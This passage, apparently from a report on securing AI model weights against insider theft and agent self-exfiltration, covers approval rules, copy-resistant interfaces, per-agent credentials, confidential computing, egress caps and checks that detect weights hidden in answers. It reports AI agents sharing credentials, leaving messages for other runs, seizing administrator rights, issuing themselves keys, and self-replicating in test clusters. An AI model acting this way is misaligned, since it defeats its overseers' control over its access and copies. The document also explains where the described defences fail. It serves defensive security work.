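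Thiergart and colleagues would make the rule stricter for the most sensitive models by requiring at least one of the two people to be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. The system would enforce the rule technically, for instance by dividing a secret so that neither person holds all of it. The draft also includes US government guidance that suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

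The rule works only if the second person considers the request. Someone who approves twenty requests a day from trusted colleagues may stop reading them, and an agent could write a plausible reason for its request. A developer should also be careful about using an AI system as the second party. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and built on each other's work across separate evaluation runs, so two agents running on the same model aren't independent in the way two employees usually are.

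Approval requirements and time limits on access delay researchers. Someone fixing a failed training run at night has to find an approver, and access may expire before the job is done. The delay is tolerable if requests are rare, which is another reason to reduce the number of people who need the weights.

Automated systems are harder to fit into this scheme. An inference server loads the weights whenever it starts, and a large service may start servers all day, so approving each load by hand is impractical. These servers need standing permission to read the weights, so the developer has to control what else they can do.

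### Running the model without reading the files

According to RAND, most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all its weights. Developers can therefore put the weights behind what RAND calls copy-resistant interfaces. The server that holds the weights accepts a prompt and returns the model's output, but has no function that returns the weight files. Customers of closed models already have only this kind of access, and a developer can limit its own staff and agents to it too.

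Of the access controls here, allowing use of the model only through an interface seems to address the insider problem most directly. An agent with full permission to use the interface still can't copy the weights through it, even if the agent is untrustworthy or an approver wasn't paying attention. The server behind the interface must be secure, however, and someone who collects enough outputs can still train an imitation of the model.

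People who test a model or build products with it will hardly notice limits on access to the weights, but those who study its internal workings or change its weights need far more than text output. Their interface has to offer more functions, each of which must be checked. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that individually permitted operations may leak data when combined.

One proposal would build the interface into hardware. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. According to the agenda, current secure hardware still runs general-purpose software, whereas the module would run none and would offer only a minimal set of functions for inference and possibly a few other tasks. Such a device should be harder to subvert than an ordinary server, but it would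 also be harder to adapt when researchers want to try something new.

### Allowing only approved software

Software allowlisting blocks every program except those on an approved list. Anthropic uses it on company devices, mainly to stop less sophisticated malware before it can steal an employee's credentials. On a server with direct access to weights, it could also stop a thief or an agent from running their own program to copy the weights.

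The inconvenience to researchers depends on where the developer applies this. On a laptop, they may occasionally have to wait for approval of a new tool. On the machines that hold the weights, Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding and require every program to pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before running. Much AI research consists of making a small change, looking at the result and making another, so these rules would slow it considerably.

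A strict allowlist gives great power to whoever approves the code. An employee or agent who can't run their own program on the weight server might still get a harmful change into a program that others approve. Anthropic has added protections for code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, developers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the critical parts.

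Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow its engineers too much. This is reasonable if the main worry is an outside attacker, but if the model itself might be an insider threat, it shouldn't have final approval over code that will run next to its own weights.

### Separate, short-lived credentials for agents

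OpenAI's incident shows why shared credentials are risky. Many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. That credential already gave agents in different runs enough access to leave messages for one another. In June, some of them used it as a starting point to gain administrator rights over the service. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

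If each agent has its own credential, a developer can give each agent only the permissions its task needs, see which agent made each request, and cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Credentials should also expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. Quick expiry matters more for agents than for people, because an agent may save a credential in a file or a message where another agent finds it weeks later.

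Short lifetimes don't help if an agent can issue its own credentials. In the July 19 events, agents in one evaluation run found key material that earlier agents had stolen and left behind, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. A developer therefore has to keep agents away from the issuing system and replace the system's keys after a theft, which it can do only if it notices the theft.

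Expiring credentials disrupt researchers less than two-party authorization does, because software can renew them automatically and nobody has to wait for a colleague. The burden is mostly engineering work, plus the occasional long experiment that fails because a credential expired partway through.

### RAND's five security levels

How far a developer should take these measures depends on whom it expects to face. RAND's report gives five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker:

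| Level | Attackers the developer should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The levels are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector likely to become practical, or if several experts testified to real uses that weren't public. It interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. The experts helped RAND estimate how capable each of the five classes of attacker was of using each vector.

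The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They are more useful for checking whether a security plan has overlooked a whole type of attack than for calculating the odds of a theft. They also date from 2024, before agents showed the hacking ability seen in the 2026 incidents. A less capable group with a good model may now be able to carry out an attack that once needed a skilled team.

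The access measures become stricter as the levels rise. RAND limits the interfaces to the weights at SL3, where insiders become part of the threat. A developer that aims only to keep out amateurs and opportunists can concentrate on its outer defences, but one working to SL3 or above has to assume that someone with a valid account may try to take the files. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would remove the weights from any network connected to the outside world.

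Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs had nearly finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3. A few might have started SL4, and some were well behind. This was an informal judgement from someone who works with the labs, and it is now a year and a half old. If it was right, many developers were only beginning to defend against insiders while giving agents more access to their systems.

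An AI agent is hard to place on the scale. Its insider access suggests SL3, but its hacking skill may be closer to that of a much better-resourced attacker and can change with the next model. So a developer can't assume that an SL3 defence designed to stop a disgruntled employee will stop its newest agent.

### Anthropic's controls and the proposed weight enclaves

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule out that it did. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government. The protections target roughly SL3, but don't cover insiders who can already reach systems that process weights.

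Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main proposal for limiting access is the weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that contains the weights and the few systems that must read them.

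| | ASL-3 controls | SL5 weight enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Activated May 2025 | Draft standard, March 2026 |
| Insiders covered | Those without access to systems that process weights | All, including models |
| Human access to weights | Second approver, physical key, stated reason, time limit | Two authorised people, one with the highest clearance |
| Software | Allowlist on company devices, extra review of sensitive code | Only tested and signed code |
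| Network | Preliminary limits on outgoing data | No outside connection, strict limits on data leaving the enclave |

The enclave sits inside a larger network that also has no outside connection. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings need the weights, so they take place in the enclave. Agents may use the model to plan and write experiments, but the experiments run in confined environments elsewhere on the larger network. The scaffolding can therefore act without running on a machine that can open the weights. An agent that took over its whole experimental environment would still have to get through the enclave's boundary to copy itself in full.

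Code that people bring into the enclave therefore remains an important route for an agent. If agents write most of a lab's training software, the reviewers who test and sign it will be checking a lot of code written by the system they are guarding against. The draft requires these checks but doesn't explain how reviewers can keep up with the volume.

Each enclave would also have to fit inside a single facility, with no direct network link to another enclave. Large transfers between them would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites might instead train separately and exchange updates by drive once a day.

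Another problem is that the proposed network forbids the online connection customers need to use the model. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The draft is designed mainly for a lab that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to accept weaker isolation.

The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. But a company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need government help to be confident in the people with access.

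## Encrypting the weights

Access controls can fail, for instance when an agent finds a valid credential or a busy colleague approves a bad request. Encrypting the weights reduces what a thief gains from such a failure. Encryption uses a secret key to turn a file into data that looks random, and only someone with the right key can turn it back. The encrypted file is about as large as the original, so an agent would still have to move just as much data, and it couldn't run the weights without the key.

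### Weights in storage, in transit and in use

Stored weights are files on a disk or in a cloud storage service. If the developer has encrypted them, someone who copies the files or steals the disk gets only scrambled data. RAND asks for this encryption even at SL1, the lowest of its security levels, with a key of at least 128 bits. A computer testing a trillion keys per second would need around 10 billion billion years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, so a thief has to find the key rather than guess it. At SL2, RAND raises the minimum to 256 bits and asks for all keys to be kept in a key management system, which stores keys and limits what other programs can do with them.

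Weights are in transit when they cross a network, for example from storage to an inference server in another data centre. If the developer encrypts the connection, someone who records the traffic gets scrambled data. This protection ends at the receiving machine, which decrypts the traffic. That machine then has a readable copy of the weights unless the developer has also encrypted the files themselves.

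While weights are in use, the server running the model normally holds them decrypted in its memory, because its processors have to multiply the actual numbers. Someone who copies them from that memory gets the complete model, however well the developer encrypted the files on disk. Homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this problem. But according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), it isn't yet practical at the scale and speed that AI inference needs.

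### Why encrypted storage is not enough

An inference server must decrypt the weights to run the model. With ordinary encrypted storage, the server has standing permission to use the key and decrypts the weights automatically when it starts. The key management system checks the server's credentials but can't verify who controls the server, so an agent that has taken it over gains its permission to use the key.

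Encrypted storage works well against a thief who copies files from a storage service or steals a backup drive. It does much less against agents with administrator control of the servers, as in OpenAI's July incident, because an administrator can normally read the memory of running programs. If one of the affected servers had been running a model whose weights were encrypted only on disk, the encryption wouldn't have protected the weights.

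### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing protects data from whoever controls the server. The hardware sets aside part of the machine as a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory even the operating system can't read. Many sources call a TEE an enclave, but it is part of a single computer, while the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard are whole sections of a network. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. An AI developer can then use a cloud provider's server without trusting the provider with its weights, though it still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

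Before a server gets the key, it has to pass attestation, a cryptographic check of its hardware and software. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can now go into ordinary cloud storage.
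2. A server starts the approved inference program inside a TEE. As the software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The server copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
4. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the TEE.
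5. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the fingerprint and the public key. The program sends this document to the key service, together with the encrypted data key.
6. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. If both checks pass, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
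7. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

Let E_K(X) mean "X encrypted with key K", and let W be the weights, D the data key, S the key service's own key and P the TEE's public key. Storage holds E_D(W) and E_S(D), and the network carries E_P(D). A thief needs D, S or the private key that matches P to recover W from these. Once the machine that first encrypted the weights has deleted its copy of D, all three keys exist in readable form only inside the key service or a TEE.

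The weights still have to reach the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this step on Nvidia's B200. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, produces its own attestation report, and releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the attestation succeeds. The hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. The weights are probably not encrypted inside the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that access controls block outside reads of the GPU's protected memory, which would explain why calculations there run at almost full speed.

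### What happens to a copy on another machine

An agent that copies the encrypted files to a rented GPU server and installs the same inference software still can't load the model without the data key. If the server doesn't have the right hardware, it can't produce a valid signature for the key service. If it has the hardware but runs a different program, the program's fingerprint doesn't match. A genuine attestation document from an approved server doesn't help either, because the key service encrypts its reply so that only that server's TEE can decrypt it.

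The fingerprint identifies the software but not the owner of the machine, so the key service should also refuse requests from machines the developer hasn't registered. This matters more for replication than for ordinary theft because an agent trying to copy itself needs only a running model, while a thief usually wants readable weights.

The high transfer rates in the Palisade tests would be much less worrying with these checks in place. If a company had encrypted the weights and kept the key out of reach, each completed transfer would have delivered only scrambled data.

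Confidential computing doesn't stop an API-only replica, which can call a model inside a TEE as easily as any other model. Encryption also can't protect open weights.

The program inside the TEE also has to be trustworthy, because it handles the decrypted weights. Attestation shows that the approved program is running, but that program may have bugs. For SL4 and above, RAND therefore wants auditors to check that the code can't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small, with as little outside software as possible. They also suggest that different parties build it separately from the same source code and compare the results, which would expose tampering during the build.

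Checking this program should be easier than checking all the software in an AI lab. It only loads and runs models, so the same version can run many models and may rarely need changing. Still, a developer should keep agents away from the machine that builds it, even if agents write most of the company's other software.

The reference design covers only inference. If a readable copy of the weights remains in a backup or on a training server, a thief can take that instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE as well. For the most dangerous models, they think even the developer might have to give up direct access to the weights from the start of training.

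### Who holds the keys

The most convenient key service for a developer to use is the cloud provider's own, which may already support attestation. But the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights, and so could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account. If the developer runs the service on its own machines, the provider can no longer do this, but the developer has to build a secure key service, which is difficult. A mistake in how the service checks attestation documents could release the key to the wrong machine.

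The key service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND effectively requires this at SL4 and SL5. This design is harder to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key if they shut down. At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method of retrieving a key, so a developer that lost one would lose every copy of the weights that depended on it.

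Anyone who can edit the key service's list of approved programs can add their own program and use it to decrypt the weights, wherever the service runs. Changes to this list and the service's other rules therefore need at least as much protection as the weights, including two-party authorization.

The model has no legitimate need for the key, because in the reference design the inference program requests it when loading the weights, before the model has produced any output. The model's scaffolding runs elsewhere and should have no credentials for the key service, no permission to change its rules and preferably no network connection to it. An agent that could request the key could copy it along with the encrypted files and decrypt them on another machine.

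An agent might get into that position without anyone intending it, as the stolen secrets in OpenAI's July incident show. Such an agent could get past a key service that requires only a password, but one that also requires attestation should block it, provided the agent can't change the service's rules. Companies that let agents manage their cloud accounts are particularly at risk of this, because a general administrator role may include permission to edit those rules.

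Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, and for especially risky models they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. Keeping it offline would suit a model that a lab uses internally better than a public service that starts new servers all day. The developer also has to remove retired programs from the approved list, especially if it retired them because of a security flaw. Replacing a stolen key protects only new copies, because the thief can still decrypt any files encrypted with the old key.

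### What it costs in performance

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed on Nvidia's B300. Most of the delay comes from moving data and commands between the main processor and the GPU, because each transfer needs extra preparation and encryption. Software that makes many small transfers therefore slows down far more than software that makes a few large ones.

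The third study in the table, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), used a GPU from the previous generation.

| Study | GPU | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, unsuitable settings or software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
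| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference, before fixes | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Inference at a fixed request rate | 15–17% |

The H100 figures are lower than the 17.7% and 21.1% in the paper because Wang and colleagues divided the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Their percentages show the extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss. They advise reserving 15–25% more capacity at first and then testing with real traffic. The first word of an answer also took 22–28% longer to arrive, which users would notice.

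An experiment by Asad and Grunseid helps explain why the results differ so much. They simulated one step of text generation, in which the processor sends the GPU about 181 separate instructions. Confidential mode increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they bundled the instructions into one package, confidential mode increased the time only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, about 4%.

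Yin and Wang also recovered much of the lost speed by changing the software. Changing one setting closed 57% of the gap in one test, and a small patch closed up to 92%, though they are less sure of the second figure. Loading a model with about 120 billion parameters in confidential mode took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with theirs. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, which makes the results better evidence for these large effects than for small differences.

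Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if the overhead looks low. But the other Blackwell study found the same cause and similar remedies, so I expect a developer with good engineers could reduce the overhead for inference to a few percent. The overhead for training is less certain, because the 10–13% figure comes from eight GPUs in one server. Developers train leading models on thousands of GPUs across many servers, and neither Blackwell study measured traffic between servers.

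### How far deployment has got

In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but it wasn't yet ready for production. Companies can now buy it. Wang and colleagues ran their tests on a confidential H100 server rented from Google Cloud, and Fortanix's *How model owners can deploy closed weight models without fearing IP theft* advertises a product for running closed-weight models on customers' own machines. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Hardware-Enabled Security*, its draft guidance on confidential computing in the cloud.

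The leading AI developers have published less about their own use of it. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announced the 2025 paper, Anthropic said it was researching and building the technology, and gave weight security as one of two main reasons. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a system for confidential inference, says that Google, Apple and Anthropic all have designs, but that Google's is hard to verify because the code is closed and Anthropic's paper gives only a high-level overview. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027 at about 70%. None of these sources shows that a leading developer already keeps all its most valuable weights encrypted in use.

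One obstacle is the variety of chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter by elsiejang1, points out that Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, did not yet support confidential computing, while Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia GPUs. If a developer protects a model on one type of chip but runs it unprotected on another, a thief can target the unprotected copy.

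Large models also need several GPUs at once. A model with 1 TB of weights needs at least six B200s, each with 183 GB of usable memory. Yin and Wang ran groups of B300s together in confidential mode, but found that attestation didn't cover the software that manages the connections between them or the routes it sets up. A key service therefore can't yet check every part of such a server before releasing the key.

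The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) argues more broadly that the infrastructure for attestation "does not work at scale". Its author supports confidential computing, which makes the criticism more credible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for SL5, the most demanding level of protection, but these are still a design.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

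*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from some fully updated machines. The researchers also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which SecurityWeek explains relies on the TEE in the main processor. Stolen attestation keys seriously weaken the design described above, because the key service can no longer verify that a signed document describes a real, protected machine.

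The chipmakers replied that physical attacks like this are out of scope for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason it plans no fix. But RAND's conditions for SL4 include protection against physical attacks, so a developer can't reach that level by turning on confidential mode in these products alone and also has to control who can touch the servers.

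An AI agent working only through software can't carry out a physical attack without a human helper. Physical attacks are mainly a threat from data centre staff, thieves who get into the building, and governments. Flaws that can be exploited through software matter more for agents. Unmitigated Risk lists several in confidential hardware since 2023, as well as a 2024 attack that recovered model weights. Developers can usually respond to software flaws with updates, provided the key service then stops accepting machines that haven't installed them.

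### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms in their statement, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect weight encryption.

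A weakness in the cipher that encrypts the weights might let someone read a stolen copy. A weakness in public-key encryption could expose the data key on its way to the TEE, and one in digital signatures could let someone forge an attestation document.

Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. The standards replace public-key encryption and signatures, so the move should strengthen key release and attestation but won't change the cipher on the weights.

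That cipher is often AES, the most widely used of its kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack doesn't affect any system in production.

A developer can re-encrypt its own files if an algorithm turns out to be weak, but not a copy that someone has already taken. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store encrypted weights until they find a way to decrypt them, perhaps by stealing the key later. A developer should therefore treat the loss of encrypted weights as a serious incident, even if nobody can run them yet.

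## Limiting and watching the data that leaves

A thief who has the key still has to get the weights out of the network, and the weights are huge. Emails, source code and passwords are so small that stealing them barely adds to normal traffic. A terabyte of weights can take minutes, days or months to send, depending on the connection's speed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay that Ryan Greenblatt first posted in February 2024, argues that their size could make weights much easier to protect than most files. If a developer caps the data leaving its inference servers tightly enough, even someone in full control of those servers might not be able to get the weights out.

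### How long a transfer takes

The minimum time follows from the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

File sizes are measured in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so the transfer time is the file size times 8, divided by the network speed. A 1 TB file is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes 800 seconds.

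| What moves | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 119 GB (the Qwen3.5 model in the Palisade test) | 95 seconds | 2.6 hours | 11 days |
| 54 GB (Qwen3.6-27B at 2 bytes per parameter) | 43 seconds | 72 minutes | 5 days |
| 50 KB of scaffolding files | Almost nothing | 0.004 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A connection so slow that the largest model takes three months to transfer can still send the scaffolding in less than half a second. An egress limit is therefore useless against an API-only replica, which copies only the scaffolding. It doesn't protect encryption keys either, since a 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 1 Mbit/s.

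### Setting the cap

An egress limit works if the transfer takes longer than the developer needs to detect it and stop it. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe speed:

maximum speed = 8 × size in bytes ÷ (seconds to detect and stop × safety margin)

If the weights take up 1 TB and it takes ten days to detect and stop the transfer, the cap on outbound data has to be below about 9 Mbit/s, or about 0.9 Mbit/s with a tenfold safety margin.

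The ten-day figure comes from the 2024 Mandiant report that the Palisade team cited. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean operatives working in IT jobs. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide for long periods, often on devices at the edge of the network that security tools don't cover.

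| Time to detect and stop | Cap for 1 TB, no margin | Cap for 1 TB, tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | 400 Mbit/s | 40 Mbit/s |
| 10 days (older median) | 9.3 Mbit/s | 0.93 Mbit/s |
| 14 days (newest median) | 6.6 Mbit/s | 0.66 Mbit/s |
| 122 days (espionage median) | 0.76 Mbit/s | 0.08 Mbit/s |

The first row uses the time between the first alert and the first shutdowns in OpenAI's July incident. A developer that detected every transfer immediately and responded that quickly could allow a network about 60 times as fast as it could with the 14-day median.

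A margin is necessary because half of all intrusions go undetected for longer than the median, and the median excludes the time a company needs to respond. A developer that watches for terabyte-sized transfers will probably detect an intrusion sooner than the typical victim, but it should measure its own detection time in exercises before relying on a figure shorter than the median.

The size in the formula should be the size of the smallest version worth stealing. If a 4-bit version of a 16-bit model is still useful to a thief, the cap has to be a quarter as high. A developer with several models also has to consider the smaller ones, because a cap that makes 1 TB take 14 days to transfer lets a 54 GB model out in 18 hours. The cap has to apply to the total data leaving all machines that can read the weights, because separate limits for each machine would add up to a higher one.

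A cap on speed only delays theft, since about 26 TB can still leave in a year at 6.6 Mbit/s. Redwood Research therefore discusses limiting the total data a model's servers may send out over its lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, an intruder can't get a complete copy out over the network, no matter how long it stays hidden.

### Anthropic's limits and the proposed physical cap

When Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025, it described most of its new security controls as established good practice but called the egress limits more unusual and experimental. It said the limits were preliminary and that it expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't that low yet. Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its security controls.

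Setting the limits had also already helped Anthropic detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Its security systems could block traffic that looked unusual. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving the weights to a network with no outside connection.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls on its weights. It wrote that the limits make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest aim than the goal it had set in 2025. It also described the weights as "multi-terabyte", so its caps could be at least twice as high as those in the table for the same delay. The next report still listed the limits, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the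 ten controls without indicating which six. Its public descriptions of the limits don't give the cap's speed, so an outsider can't check it against the rule above.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. This block restricts where data can go, but an approved connection can still carry too much, so a developer also needs an egress limit, which restricts how much data leaves.

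Anthropic's progress towards complete isolation has been slower. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the physical security that such environments would need.

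Other developers have at least discussed similar limits. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a physical cap on the data leaving each weight enclave, and its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former one from Google DeepMind. Their contributions don't show that either company has adopted such a cap.

The physical part of the proposal matters for AI agents in particular because an agent that gains administrator control of a network may be able to change a software limit, but it can't make a slow cable faster. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even if every other security measure fails. Redwood Research suggests something similar and would add several independent devices to count the outgoing data, some made by unusual manufacturing processes so that a single hardware flaw wouldn't affect them all.

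### Traffic that has to leave

A low cap is easiest for a lab that uses its best model only internally, because a public service has to send answers to customers all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. That averages 93 Mbit/s, about 14 times the cap that the newest median allows for 1 TB. An intruder that could use all of that traffic could take 1 TB of weights in a day.

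Redwood Research argues that the problem may be smaller than it looks for a developer's most powerful model, because the model's total output probably won't exceed the size of its weights by more than a few orders of magnitude. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter, so a 500-billion-parameter model would train on about 10 trillion tokens. If customers wanted vastly more output than that, the developer would often do better to spend more on training a stronger model.

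Suppose the model generates 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. At 2 bytes each, they would take up 20 TB, 20 times as much as the weights. The essay suggests compressing this output with a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. The weaker model runs both inside and outside the protected network and predicts what the stronger one will write, so the protected servers only have to send corrections to its predictions. In an optimistic case, each token would need 0.1 bits, and all 10 trillion would take up 125 GB, an eighth of the size of the weights.

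The developer can reduce the traffic further by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside and not sending a customer's prompt back out.

Greenblatt says that he isn't a security expert and that the ratio of output to model size is very uncertain. He gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the data centre physically, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence without such a strong guarantee. The estimate is also nearly three years old, and models now produce more output because they work for hours as agents. The scheme was always weaker for cheaper models, which generate far more text for their size.

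Even a perfect limit on outgoing data may not stop an intruder from running the model where it is, without the developer's monitoring. For an agent, this could mean starting a copy of itself inside the data centre, as the agents in the Shanghai cluster tests did.

A cap on outgoing data also slows legitimate research transfers. If stealing a 1 TB checkpoint takes 14 days, so does sending it to another of the company's own data centres. A developer can give large internal transfers a faster route, but then it has to guard that route as carefully as the weights. Alternatively, it can use the encrypted drives proposed in the SL5 draft, which don't leave a fast network route open. Moving one 1 TB drive a day transfers as much data as a 93 Mbit/s connection.

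Researchers could also work closer to the weights. Redwood Research proposes putting the researchers' computers in an adjoining data centre with its own limit on outgoing traffic. Large experiments could then exchange data locally, and only the results would have to leave.

### Checking that answers match the model

Someone who controls an inference server might be able to send data out in the model's ordinary answers. An egress limit can't block those answers without shutting down the service. But the developer has the model, so it can check what the answers should have been.

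A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the inference software then picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should pick the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues use this in three steps:

1. The gateway between the inference servers and the customers records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and software.
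2. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of these requests with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates significant differences.

Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it, because the second server already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in parallel instead of writing them one at a time.

The two answers can differ even if nobody has interfered. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, which occasionally changes the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The system therefore calculates how plausible each token is, given normal rounding differences. To avoid detection, an intruder has to stay within these small variations, which greatly reduces how much data it can send.

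The time needed to take the weights this way is:

days = size of the weights ÷ (data sent per day × share the intruder can use)

For a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the share to less than 0.5%. With 1 TB of weights and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, the time needed to send out the weights rises from one day to more than 200, which is longer than even the espionage median. For a service with ten times the traffic, the same method would give only about 20 days, so the service would have to improve the method or detect intruders faster.

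The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. A developer that makes a million checks a day would get 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. The guarantee also holds only if the checking server and the records are secure, the intruder cannot predict which answers the developer will check, and the data has no other way out.

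In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr show how much false alarms matter. The earlier paper hadn't specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so they first tried an alarm that went off at the first token its method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off for 98–100% of honest streams of 250 answers and completely missed the simpler of two simulated leaks.

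Their own test collects evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(A − q)

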